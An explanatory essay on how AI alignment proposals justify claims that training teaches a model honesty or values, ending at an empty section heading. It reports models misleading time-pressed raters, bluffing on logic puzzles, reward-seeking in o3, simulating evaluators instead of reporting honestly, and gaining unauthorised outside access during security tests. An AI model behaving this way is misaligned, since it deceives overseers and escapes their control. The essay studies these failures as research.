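# How AI alignment proposals justify claims about what training teaches a model

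## What does it mean to say that training on X teaches a model Y?

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems act as their designers and users intend. Most practical proposals rely on training. Developers train a model on some material X, such as example answers, documents or a scheme of rewards, and expect it to learn some quality Y, such as honesty, human values or sound ethical reasoning. Developers can feed X to a computer directly, but Y has to develop inside the model as a result of training, and whether it does is a factual question about the finished model.

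### How training changes a network

A neural network is a long calculation whose outcome depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. A modern language model has billions of them. Training needs a measure of how badly the network does on some examples, called the loss. For each parameter, the training program works out whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and by how much. The list of these slopes is the gradient. The program then moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

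θ(new) = θ(old) − η · ∇L(θ(old))

Here θ stands for the parameters, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient and η for the step size. Training repeats this update many times. No term in the formula refers to a concept. Any change that lowers the loss on the current examples counts as an improvement, regardless of how it affects the network's output on other inputs.

Language models are trained in stages. In pretraining, the network predicts each next word in a vast body of text, and the loss is high when it gives the actual next word a low probability. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data. When that data consists of demonstrations, which are good answers written out in full, the network learns to predict them in the same way.

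In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers instead of learning from pre-written ones. A grader gives each answer a number, called the reward, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) uses an algorithm that samples several answers to the same prompt, compares each reward with the group's average and reinforces the answers above it. If all the answers in a group get the same reward, their rewards don't change the model.

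Because people cannot grade millions of answers by hand, developers who train on human preferences collect a limited number of human judgements, train a second network (the reward model) to predict them, and run reinforcement learning on its scores. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes whether an answer is correct, whether a rater with limited time approves of it, and what score the reward model gives it, which is the only one of the three used to update the language model.

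*Reward is not the optimization target* argues that a reward strengthens whatever computation led to the action. The essay therefore proposes replacing the word "reward", which suggests a prize that the model wants, with "cognition-updater". On this account, a model may come to aim at reward itself, but that is only one possible outcome of training.

### The parts of the claim

A concept here means a way of sorting cases that extends beyond any list of examples. Someone who has the concept of honesty can apply it to an answer nobody has given before. A network can only hold a concept in the numbers it computes between input and output, and a pattern in those numbers that tracks the concept is an internal representation of it. The training distribution is the range of inputs from which the training examples are drawn, together with how often each kind of input occurs. Generalisation is what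 the network does with inputs it did not train on. Many different concepts can sort the training examples in the same way, so the examples alone do not determine which one the network learns. Inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and training method to settle on some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well, also helps determine this.

A claim that training on X teaches a model Y has three parts. The training signal is whatever the process uses to change the model. The intended concept is what the designers say the model will learn from that signal. The warrant is the reason they give for expecting the model to learn it.

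A method from the AI company OpenAI illustrates all three. In OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), a model first answers a request and then writes a "confession", a separate report on how well it followed its instructions. A reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the main answer. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) hypothesize that this training will teach models to confess with maximal honesty. The training signal is the reward model's score, and the intended concept is honesty about the model's own conduct. As its warrant, OpenAI suggests that a truthful account with evidence is generally easier to produce than a coherent fabrication that would fool the reward model. The company calls this a key assumption. Because it concerns relative difficulty, it could hold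 for one model and fail for a more capable one.

### An example: rewarding answers that raters mark as honest

Suppose developers want to teach a model honesty, so they hire people to mark each of its answers as honest or not and reward the model for answers marked honest. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines an answer as truthful if it is true, and as honest if it reports what the system considers most probable. A rater cannot see what the system considers probable and, on a hard question, does not know the truth either, so the mark records the rater's impression of the answer.

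Rival concepts are other concepts that would earn about the same marks. One is "say what raters will believe". *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a version of it for an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond and answers questions about what is happening in the vault. A "direct translator" puts what the system has worked out into human terms, while a "human simulator" gives the answer a person would reach from the camera footage. As long as people can tell from the footage what happened, both give the same answers and earn the same reward. Their answers differ when someone has tampered with the camera so that it shows a diamond that is no longer there.

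The other rival is "use a hedged, candid style". A scoring prompt printed in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) shows how a reward could favour this style. The prompt lists phrases such as "I guess" and "probably" as indicators of uncertainty. On its scale of 1 to 5, a confident answer that is entirely wrong gets 1, and an unconfident answer that is equally wrong gets 2. A model could gain the extra point by adding "I guess" to every answer, without assessing how reliable each one is. By contrast, *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that the people who annotated ordinary preference data were biased against hedging words, and the reward model it examined scored plain statements highest. In both cases, wording can change the score even when the content stays the same.

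| Situation | Honesty | "Say what raters will believe" | "Use a hedged, candid style" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is unsure and the rater can check | Gives its best guess and admits doubt | Gives its best guess and admits doubt | Gives its best guess and admits doubt |
| The rater holds a common false belief | Corrects it | Repeats it | Either, with caveats |
| The model is certain and the rater cannot check | Answers plainly | Gives whatever will look right | Hedges anyway |
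| The model cut a corner that nobody can see | Reports it | Keeps quiet | Apologises for possible errors in general |

If most of the training questions resemble the top row, the marks do little to favour one column over another.

### Four strengths of claim

The weakest claim the developers could make about their model is a behaviour claim, that its answers are honest on questions like those the raters saw. Even this claim needs support from some check other than the raters' own marks. Wen and colleagues trained small language models with reinforcement learning on reading-comprehension questions and programming problems, then recruited people to judge the answers under a time limit. Approval rose by 6.0 and 9.4 points on the reading questions, depending on the reward model, and by 14.3 points on the programs, while correctness barely changed. With one of the reward models, the share of wrong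 reading answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. Time pressure may explain much of the effect's size, since the evaluators had three minutes for passages of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the target was correctness rather than honesty. Still, a developer who looked only at approval would have concluded that the training had succeeded.

A generalisation claim adds that the model is honest on inputs unlike the training questions, such as questions no rater could have checked. Good behaviour in training is weak evidence for this. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) pushed models towards one trait at a time and measured 23 others. Fine-tuning on 50 demonstrations of cooperation also made all three models more willing to comply with harmful requests, which someone reading the demonstrations would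 probably not have guessed. The paper ran each combination only once, so the individual figures are rough.

Testing a model on unfamiliar inputs gives limited evidence of what training taught it. OpenAI tried its confession-trained model on test sets that differed from the training data and were designed to provoke misbehaviour, and the model broke its instructions without confessing in an average of 4.4% of cases. This is evidence of generalisation, but the figure can cover only cases in which someone can tell whether the model complied. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) makes the same point about training on an easier stand-in for the real task: success on the stand-in is evidence only about behaviour in the setting that was evaluated.

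A representation claim is about the inside of the network. In the example, the claim is that the network contains a representation of honesty, distinct from one of what raters will believe, and uses it to produce its answers. Correct answers on new questions are only indirect evidence for this, because different internal calculations can produce the same output. Examining the network's internal activity is more direct, but showing that the network contains a representation doesn't show that it uses it. Bottman and Oblomkov trained models on logic puzzles that ask whether a conclusion follows from given facts and rules, and deliberately rewarded the verdict "derivable" even when it came without a valid proof. When the reward for an honest verdict was too low by comparison, the models learned to bluff, answering "derivable" on most or all of the puzzles that had no derivation. For one set of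 these puzzles, the experimenters had fitted a probe, a small classifier that reads a concept off a network's internal activity, before reinforcement learning began. The probe could still read the right answer after honesty had collapsed, so the model still contained the information that its verdicts contradicted. To show that a model uses a representation, an experimenter has to make a causal intervention, changing the internal activity and checking whether the answers change as predicted.

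The strongest claim is the motivation claim, that the model's choices aim at honesty even where aiming at something else would score equally well. A network could represent honesty very well and constantly rely on that representation because its grader rewards honest answers. The representation claim would then be true, but the model would still be aiming at the grader's reward.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found behaviour of this sort in versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points of a reinforcement-learning run. They made two copies of each version and fine-tuned them on invented documents. One copy read that graders reward finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other read the reverse. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted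 tool that it needed to complete the task. The two copies of an early version behaved much alike, but in a late version, honesty depended heavily on which documents the copy had read. A good honesty score from the copy that expected graders to reward honesty would therefore have been misleading about its motive, even though it described the behaviour accurately. The run aimed at capabilities and included no safety training, so the result does not carry over directly to released models. The test also does not show whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

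The four claims are ordered by how much the evidence has to rule out, not by strict logical implication. For example, a model could sincerely aim at honesty and still fail at it in an unfamiliar setting because it lacks the skill.

### Situations without a training signal

For many products a behaviour claim is enough. A program that sorts photographs will mostly process photographs like those it trained on, and its owner can correct the occasional mistake. Alignment proposals usually need more, because they concern systems that will act in situations their developers did not foresee or could not have graded. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes four cases in which a model gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during a security test. The test instructions described a simulation with no internet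 access, but a misconfiguration had connected the model to the open internet. A search that began with about 481 million transcripts found no further cases as severe, and four cases among so many would barely change an average measure of how well a model behaves.

A model that has learned to say what raters will believe, rather than to report honestly, does no harm on ordinary questions, since the raters are right. Its answers become bad when people can no longer check them, which is when people most need an honest report. Friedl and colleagues prove that this risk can remain even if every mark given during training is correct, so more careful marking does not remove it. Published test scores are hard to interpret for a related reason. Cotra (2026) observes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but that it is hard to tell whether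 training simply taught the models to game the benchmarks.

### Unjustified claims and false claims

This doesn't show that the model in the example would be dishonest. Christiano and colleagues say only that it is not obvious which of their two reporters training would find. Developers who reward rater-approved honesty and give no warrant for their claim may still get an honest model, because the inductive bias of their method happens to favour one. Their claim would then be true, even though it was unjustified when they made it. A claim backed by a careful argument and good tests can also turn out to be false.

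An audit of such a claim assesses how well it is supported, without settling whether it is true. Reviews of company safety reports already work this way. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's February 2026 argument that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low, and concluded, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." The risk could still have been very low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's August report, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

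Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) made both judgements in another METR review of the August report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low, but found the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence. They agreed mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and much less because of the alignment training. A company that took their agreement as an endorsement of the training would be relying on a reason that weakens as models become more capable.

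## How do published alignment proposals justify the step?

Proposals usually state the training signal and the intended concept clearly, but leave readers to work out why training on that signal would teach that concept. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger suggested a remedy in his 2021 essay *How do we become confident in the safety of a machine learning system?* He asks developers to write a "training story" that explains what sort of model they expect from training and why.

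### Training stories

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) defines the two parts of a training story. The training goal is a mechanistic description of what developers want the model to be doing. The training rationale is their explanation of how and why they think training will produce such a model.

Hubinger's original example is a network that learns to recognise cats from labelled photographs. The goal needs a specification, which describes what should happen inside the network. Here, the network should use visual rules of thumb like those of human vision. The goal also needs an argument for its desirability, a reason to think that every model fitting the specification would do the job safely. One harmful mechanism that fits the specification defeats this argument. A collection of visual rules has no aims beyond the photograph, whereas an agent that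 valued classifying cats for its own sake might have some.

The rationale starts with constraints, the conditions that any model produced by training must meet. The cat classifier has to fit the labelled photographs, and its architecture has to be able to compute the solution. The cat-valuing agent might also meet both conditions, so the developers need what Hubinger calls nudges, which are reasons to expect the intended model rather than another that meets the constraints. For example, they might argue that visual rules of thumb are the simplest way to fit the photographs. Most of what this report calls the warrant consists of nudges.

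The story was partly false because its guess about human-like vision was wrong. Image-recognition networks classify ordinary photographs well, but researchers found that they use different cues from people. Hubinger considers it a strength of the scheme that a story can be specific enough to turn out wrong.

He also warns against a rationale that consists only of an argument about inductive bias. Such an argument gives developers no way to check during training whether the model is learning what they intended, so they have to get everything right before training begins.

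### Six warrants and what they assume

The reasons that proposals give fall into about six groups, and many proposals combine several.

A common justification is that the intended concept scores best. For example, if honest answers earn the highest reward, training should produce an honest model. This assumes that no rival concept scores as well, even where the graders make mistakes, and that training finds the best-scoring solution. Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* disputes the further inference that the model will aim at the reward. To support the justification, developers would have to show that only one solution gets the best score and measure how close real training comes to it.

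Others expect a network to learn the intended concept because it is simplest. John Wentworth suggested in 2020 that an accurate model of human values might be simpler than a detailed model of how people collected the training data, even though the detailed model would fit the data better. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, doubts that the concept people want is generally simpler than nearby ones they don't want. For example, both "don't be misleading" and "don't get caught being misleading" require a model of what the other person believes. Byrnes expects a system to learn the rule about getting caught earlier, because it is more directly connected to people's visible annoyance. Justifying the step by simplicity requires experiments that train comparable networks on data that fits both concepts and test which one they learn.

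A third possibility is that the model already learns the concept of honesty in pretraining. A model that predicts text about honesty well probably represents honesty somewhere, so later training may only have to select that representation. The unstated assumption is that training will select honesty rather than a similar concept, such as "what people describe as honest". Researchers can test this with causal interventions on the model's representations of honesty and similar concepts.

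Some researchers argue that because people can learn a concept, a machine can too. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, discusses a proposal to train agents in an environment that favours cooperation, imitating the evolutionary pressures that made humans cooperative. He worries that the agents might cooperate with each other but not with people, just as people might not cooperate with very different aliens. The analogy with humans holds only if the machine shares whatever makes the learning work in people, so its proponents need to identify what that is and show that the machine has it.

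Good test results are direct evidence for a behaviour claim. They support a generalisation claim only if the tests include inputs on which the intended concept and its rivals give different answers (conflict tests). Without such inputs, tests cannot detect goal misgeneralisation, in which a model competently pursues a goal that only coincided with the intended one during training. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) points out that such a model can also behave as intended throughout safety testing. Testers also have to assume that the model would act the same way if it could not tell that it was being tested.

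Finally, developers may plan to inspect the network and discard it if it has learned the wrong thing. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) reports that Olah, who then led an OpenAI team that studied the insides of networks, calls this a mulligan, the golf term for a free second shot. The plan works only if the inspection tools reliably find the fault and the model does not deceive them. Olah's team measured its progress with an "auditing game". One researcher secretly alters a network, for instance so that it labels pictures of a dog and a cat together as rifles, and another has to find the change using only inspection tools. A high success rate would be good evidence that the tools can find planted faults, but faults that arise in training might look different.

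Tests and inspection can reveal that training went wrong. The other four warrants are predictions, and developers who rely on them alone may not notice a failure.

### Learning from human feedback

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) built a research programme around reward models, which learn from a user's feedback while their scores train an agent. They state the crucial claim as one of two numbered assumptions: "We can learn user intentions to a sufficiently high accuracy."

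"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" argues that a model can learn what users intend, partly because most humans can learn what others intend. It adds that machine learning has learned other fuzzy concepts, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs, when given enough labelled examples. These are reasonable grounds for a claim about behaviour. But feedback on a complicated task records only what the user noticed about the result, whereas anyone can see whether a photograph shows a cat. The paper's second assumption, that for many tasks judging an outcome is easier than producing it, is meant to address this problem. Where judging is still too hard, the paper proposes that agents already trained this way help the user evaluate the next one.

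Leike and colleagues also give a short proof that if any course of behaviour avoids all the problems on their list, then some reward function exists whose best-scoring behaviour avoids them too. But the proof gives no reason to think that training on feedback will find such a reward function.

The proposal also takes a step from the reward model to the agent that its numbered assumptions don't cover. It states, "If we understand the reward function, we know what the agent is optimizing for," and concludes that developers would then know whether the agent's intentions match the user's. This claim about the agent's motivation rests on an unstated justification, that the intended concept scores best. But an agent could score well on a perfectly correct reward model while pursuing something else that merely coincided with it in training.

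Leike and colleagues say that their proposal is not guaranteed to succeed, and they mention poor performance outside the training distribution as a relevant problem. Reward models have since become a routine part of training language models. In an experiment by Wen and colleagues, people under time pressure accepted more wrong answers from a model after it was trained, which suggests that the assumption about easy evaluation can fail even on reading-comprehension questions.

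Hubinger describes a more modest version in which the agent learns to halt when a situation differs too much from its training. Developers could then rely on a behaviour claim, as long as the agent reliably recognises unfamiliar situations. Even within those limits, he found it very hard to tell whether all the feedback together would produce a correct reward model.

OpenAI's 2022 alignment plan extended the feedback approach. The company wanted to train an AI system to do alignment research, using human feedback and other models that help people evaluate the work. As a training story, the plan has a large gap because its goal specifies the desired behaviour, useful alignment research, but not the mechanism that would produce it. The plan also gives more detail on how to build a good training signal than on why a good signal would yield an aligned system. The implied warrant is again that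 the intended concept scores best, together with a hope that a narrow research assistant will be easier to align than a general system.

That hope is questionable, because an assistant that made real progress on alignment would need wide knowledge and growing control over the research. OpenAI conceded that aligning such a model "might not be fundamentally easier" than aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with abilities as broad as a human's. The best defence of the plan is that people could safely use weak assistants before understanding how they work, and then use them to understand stronger ones. This defence works only if alignment gets harder gradually as models improve. OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team to pursue the plan in 2023 and disbanded it in 2024.

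### Training a model only to predict

Olah's idea of "microscope AI" avoids the need to give a system good goals. Developers train a network to predict some body of data and use inspection tools to check that it does nothing else. They then study what the network has learned about the data, and people act on that knowledge. Hubinger illustrates the difference with Google Translate, which gives users translations, whereas a microscope would give them access to the network's knowledge of language.

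The plan depends on prediction teaching the network concepts that people can understand. Olah's reason for expecting this, as Hubinger reports it, is that "neural networks really do seem to learn meaningful features". He gives some evidence and states a limit, which is more than most proposals offer. Olah had noticed that stronger image networks, such as InceptionV1, often have clearer concepts than weaker ones, such as the older AlexNet. He expected this to continue up to roughly human-level performance, after which the concepts would still be crisp but increasingly alien.

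Checking that the network only predicts may be harder. Hubinger points out that a good model of the world should be able to answer questions such as "what is the best action for this agent?", which seems to require some of the optimisation that the inspectors are supposed to rule out. A network might also begin to optimise, and hide that it is doing so, before the tools could detect it. Olah himself thought that microscopes were unlikely to compete commercially with agents, systems that act in the world. So far he has been right, since by 2025 Bengio and colleagues were describing leading companies as focused on general-purpose agents.

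Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues instead want to use a predictor's output, by asking it to predict useful documents such as the results of human research on AI safety. They first list what a pretrained language model might be, from a loose collection of rules of thumb to a deceptive agent seeking power. They write that developers who know only that a model was trained on prediction can't safely do anything with it, because it could behave in any way on unfamiliar inputs.

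They argue that "language model pre-training is relatively unlikely to produce deceptive agents", and that inspection may cover the remaining risk. This argument rests on their belief that prediction is a simpler objective than others developers might try to instil, which they say needs further argument.

Even a pure predictor could have learned one of several concepts. Asked for an article from 2050, it might predict what people will write in 2050, or what a present-day article with a 2050 date would say. Training text from the past is consistent with both. The paper reports a test in which an early GPT-3.5 model was asked whether newspaper articles were authentic. The model often rejected articles dated after 2022 that it had accepted with earlier dates, and it might reject an article dated 2050 but accept the same one dated 2100. The paper treats this as weak evidence that the model regards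 text from the future as fiction.

They were also unsure whether a model would still be a predictor after reinforcement learning. Højmark and colleagues later found reward-seeking behaviour in o3, which adds to that doubt.

### Attaching value to a concept the system already has

*Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI* (Byrnes, 2023) relies on concepts the AI has already learned. Byrnes's plan is for a future system that, like the brain as he describes it, has one part that models the world and another that assigns each thought a positive or negative value. He compares the intervention to hearing your hero declare that the moon is wonderful. You start to like anything that involves the moon, take up moon-gazing and would oppose a villain who planned to blow up the moon.

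In Byrnes's plan, developers would find the internal activity that corresponds to "human flourishing" and edit the system so that it assigns this concept a very high value. Byrnes argues that a system that has read a lot of human language "will have certainly learned the human concept", because otherwise it could not understand people who use the phrase. This inference is plausible as a claim about what the network contains. The plan needs much more than that, because it also depends on a claim about what the system will pursue after the edit.

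Byrnes notes that if developers find the concept by watching which neurons respond when someone in a video says "human flourishing", they may instead have found the concept of "a person saying the words 'human flourishing'". He proposes studying when those neurons are active and what they connect to before making the edit. He rejected "I am being corrigible and helpful" as a target partly because developers would have to catch the system being sincerely helpful, and its actions could look the same if it were only pretending.

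He says at the outset that he has no strong reason to believe the plan would or wouldn't work. By 2025 he had become more pessimistic. His main concern in the later essay is that a concept is a bundle of associations that shifts as a system learns more. When people ask whether a strange new situation counts as flourishing, they consult their own moral reactions, so to them the word seems to extend naturally to new cases. An edited system would lack those reactions and could extend the concept in ways that people would consider blatantly wrong.

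Byrnes expects readers to object that language models already give sensible verdicts on science-fiction scenarios. He replies that these scenarios are not really unfamiliar, because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. One commenter on the essay disagreed, arguing that models such as Claude Opus can reason about fairly unfamiliar cases using moral intuitions picked up from text and later training. The commenter added that people also learn much of their morality from culture, since for most of history almost nobody objected to slavery, even while living alongside slaves. The two disagree about how much moral judgement depends on innate human instincts. If most of it comes from culture, the justification from pretraining is considerably stronger.

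### An objective with a single best solution

The most developed version of the argument that the intended concept scores best comes from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would estimate how likely statements are to be true, without pursuing goals in the world. One component generates theories that could explain the available data, and the other answers questions by averaging over those theories. The weight of each theory should follow Bayes' rule:

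P(theory | data) ∝ P(theory) × P(data | theory)

P(theory) is the theory's weight before the data comes in, and is higher for short theories. P(data | theory) is the probability the theory gives the data, and ∝ means "is proportional to". Because the weights must add up to one, only one set of weights satisfies the rule. Some training methods have a loss that reaches zero only when a network reproduces the required probabilities exactly. Bengio and colleagues therefore write that their objective "has a single optimal solution", and that more computing power brings the network closer to it.

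This is a better justification than "honest answers get high marks", because any model that reaches zero loss must give the same probabilities as the intended solution. Real training doesn't reach zero loss, though. The paper acknowledges that this leaves room for unexpected behaviour, which it aims to control with confidence intervals and safety filters. A unique solution also helps only if it solves the right problem. A network could calculate the exact probability of "X is true" but treat the phrase as meaning something closer to "people would say X".

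Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, try to rule out that rival through the form of the training data. Most text enters the training set as a report that some source asserted X, and the network must also treat "X is true" as a possible explanation for the assertion. One objection is that almost everything people write outside mathematics and science is assertion, so the training set would contain few plain facts and the network might never learn what the factual form means. Bengio and colleagues reply that explaining assertions gives it practice with that form in every subject. They expect the network to favor factual explanations because a single fact can account for what many people say. They call this an empirical premise that still needs validation, and they do not provide a finished algorithm for sorting the data.

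Their safety argument concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, defined as one likely to cause serious harm even with a filter that blocks outputs it judges too risky. Its central result is an inequality:

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

If all possible predictors are grouped by their loss, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when networks are initialized at random, and C is an upper limit on how much training can multiply that share within a group. With invented numbers, if at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in any group at the start and training can multiply that share by at most a thousand, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

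Bengio and colleagues prove the inequality but only argue that C and R are small. R should be small because the harms in question require many coordinated errors, such as repeatedly rating the steps of a harmful plan as safe. C should be small because training uses a fixed dataset and never rewards a predictor for what happens after people act on its predictions. A goal-seeking process might still arise inside the network, but Bengio and colleagues argue that such a predictor would need the same coordinated errors and would therefore be one of the rare dangerous ones.

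That answer depends mostly on C. Training is very selective, so the rarity of dangerous networks among random ones offers little reassurance unless training doesn't tend to favour them. Whether it does is a question about inductive bias. The paper acknowledges that accidental correlations could raise the share of dangerous networks, and its guarantee doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or agents built on top of the predictor.

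The table compares the six proposals by the strongest claim that each needs in order to work.

| Proposal | Training signal | Intended concept | Main warrant | Claim needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward modelling (2018) | Scores learned from a user's feedback | The user's intentions | People learn it; scores best | Motivation |
| Microscope AI (2019) | Prediction of a body of data | Understandable concepts, with no optimisation | Inspection will catch errors | Representation |
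| OpenAI's alignment plan (2022) | Human feedback with help from models | Aligned research assistance | Scores best | Generalisation |
| Conditioning predictive models (2023) | Prediction of text | Pure prediction | Simplest, with inspection | Motivation |
| Byrnes's plan (2023) | Human language, followed by a direct edit | Human flourishing | Pretraining supplies it | Motivation |
| Scientist AI (2025–26) | Fit to Bayesian probabilities | Honest probability estimates | Scores best, with a unique solution | Generalisation, and absence of hidden goals |

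## Why does the training signal leave the learned concept open?

Developers often expect a model to learn the intended concept because that concept scores best in training. This argument fails if another concept scores just as well. A model with only two adjustable weights can illustrate how this happens, and it is small enough to check by hand.

### Two features that agree in training

Suppose every example has two features and a label, which is either +1 or −1. The intended feature, which the developers want the model to use, is 1 when the label is +1 and −1 when it is −1. The other feature is a shortcut, a cue that happens to go with the label in training. It is 3 when the label is +1 and −3 when it is −1. Every training input is therefore either (1, 3) or (−1, −3). The model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results:

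score = w₁ × intended feature + w₂ × shortcut

A positive score means +1 and a negative score means −1. The loss is the squared error, (score − label)². Both kinds of example give the same loss, (w₁ + 3w₂ − 1)², so training only has to make w₁ + 3w₂ equal to 1.

Gradient descent starts here with both weights at zero. Because the shortcut is three times as large, the loss is three times as steep for w₂ as for w₁, so each update moves w₂ three times as far. With a step size of 0.01, the first update gives the weights (0.02, 0.06) and a score of 0.2 on the input (1, 3). The second gives (0.036, 0.108) and a score of 0.36. Each update removes a fifth of the remaining error, and the weights approach (0.1, 0.3), where the loss is zero.

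For the input (1, −3), the intended feature points to +1 and the shortcut to −1. The model's score is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, which has the wrong sign. The developers would have had no warning, because the model fits the training data perfectly and would also pass a test on any number of new examples in which the features agree.

Many other weights fit the training data equally well:

| Weights (w₁, w₂) | Score on (1, 3) | Score on (1, −3) |
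|---|---|---|
| (4, −1) | 1 | 7 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (1/2, 1/6) | 1 | 0 |
| (0.1, 0.3) | 1 | −0.8 |
| (0, 1/3) | 1 | −1 |

A perfect fit gives the right sign on (1, −3) only if w₁ is above one half. The training data do not favour values above or below one half, so the outcome depends on the training method and its starting point. For example, suppose someone records the shortcut in larger units, so that its value is 0.3 instead of 3. The data contain the same information, but gradient descent from zero now ends near (0.92, 0.28). The conflict input becomes (1, −0.3), and the model gives it a score of about 0.83, which has the right sign.

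A head start can have the same effect. In the original units, gradient descent from (0.5, 0) ends at (0.55, 0.15) and gives (1, −3) a score of 0.1, which is barely correct. This illustrates, on a small scale, the hope that pretraining has already supplied the intended concept. A smaller head start, from (0.4, 0), would still leave the model on the wrong side.

The developers can also fix the problem with data. If they add the input (1, −3) with the label +1, a perfect fit has to satisfy two equations:

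w₁ + 3w₂ = 1 and w₁ − 3w₂ = 1

The only solution is now (1, 0), which ignores the shortcut, and gradient descent with a small enough step reaches it from any starting point. So the right data can identify the concept that a model has learned, although a perfect fit alone does not.

The fix was easy here because the developers knew about the shortcut, could construct an input on which the two features disagreed, and knew the correct label for it. If a third feature had matched the intended one in every example, including the added one, the model could have relied on that feature instead. Developers of language models don't have a complete list of the concepts a model could learn in place of the intended one, and for some of those concepts, they can't supply the correct label for an input that would distinguish the two.

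### Questions that nobody can mark

The difficulty in training a model to be honest is that developers can't label answers they can't check. Christiano, Cotra and Xu called this the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, where "latent" means hidden from the person asking. Friedl and colleagues illustrate it with an AI that answers questions about weather reports. The reports give temperature, rainfall and wind speed, so the developers can mark answers about those, but they don't mention sunshine. The AI may be able to infer whether the sun was shining, but the developers can't reward it for a correct answer because they don't know the answer. They have to hope that an AI trained to answer honestly about temperature will also answer honestly about sunshine.

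Economists have ways of getting people to reveal what they privately know. For instance, in a sealed auction where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, bidders do best by bidding what the object is worth to them. But this incentive depends on the auctioneer handing over the object. A language model in everyday use gets no reward for an honest answer, so training has to make it answer honestly even when it isn't rewarded.

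Friedl and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to describe the problem. In these diagrams, points stand for facts about the world, the AI's decisions and its reward. An arrow means that one thing directly influences another, and an arrow into a decision means that the AI has that information when it decides. In the weather example, arrows run from the sunshine to the measurements, but none runs to the reward. The diagram represents changed circumstances, such as a jammed wind gauge or reports from a hotter country, as changes in the probabilities. An agent is "robustly capable" in a set of circumstances if it earns the highest possible expected reward in all of them.

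They define honesty as giving one's best guess. Rewarding an agent for each true answer therefore rewards honesty, because the agent does best by giving its best guess. They also prove that, in suitable environments, a sufficiently capable agent with enough information to work out the truth is honest exactly when it is truthful.

The training signal can reward something other than the intended concept equally well. Friedl and colleagues call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if the same behaviour is best for both in all the training circumstances. Suppose an engineer labels computer code as correct or faulty, and every label is right. A model could learn to predict either whether code is correct or what the engineer would say, and the difference would show only on code with a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice. Such code corresponds to the input (1, −3), except that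 the engineer would label it wrongly.

A model that has learned to predict the engineer's verdict is an "evaluation simulator". The impossibility theorem says that training may produce one instead of an honest agent under these conditions:

- Training rewards an answer when it matches the evaluator's best guess.
- The evaluator makes no mistakes in any of the training circumstances.
- The evaluator does make mistakes in some circumstances outside training.
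- The training strategy is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable in training.

Suppose an agent competently predicts the evaluator's verdict everywhere. In training, the verdict is always true, so the agent's answers there are also the best possible by the standard of truth. A strategy that might produce any agent with the best possible training behaviour might therefore produce this one. Outside training, the agent will repeat the evaluator's mistakes, which makes it a case of goal misgeneralisation.

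If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, repeating those mistakes gets more reward than honesty does. Friedl and colleagues prove that every robustly capable agent will then be dishonest in almost all environments with one decision that affects only the reward. Random mistakes need not have this effect, because the agent cannot anticipate them.

The impossibility theorem applies only to strategies that are "indifferent" between two agents. Friedl and colleagues define a strategy as indifferent if, for all the developers know, it may output either one. Gradient descent in the two-weight example is not indifferent, because anyone who knows the starting point and the units can calculate where it will end up. If researchers could show that their training method reliably favours honest reporting over simulating the evaluator, the theorem would not apply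 to it, even if all the feedback depended on behaviour.

Friedl and colleagues summarise the result more broadly as showing that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour produces an honest agent with certainty. The theorem does not show that honesty is unlikely or give it any probability, so a method that produced honest models 99 times out of 100 would be compatible with it. Developers might also avoid this limit by using feedback that depends on more than behaviour, which Friedl and colleagues suggest could come from tools for inspecting networks.

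Their setting is easier than the real one in one respect, because they assume that the AI and its developers divide the world into the same variables and that every question clearly refers to one of them. They think their results also apply to systems that are not agents, including the Scientist AI. Its designers hope to remove this kind of ambiguity by marking facts and assertions differently.

### Selecting a behaviour the model already has

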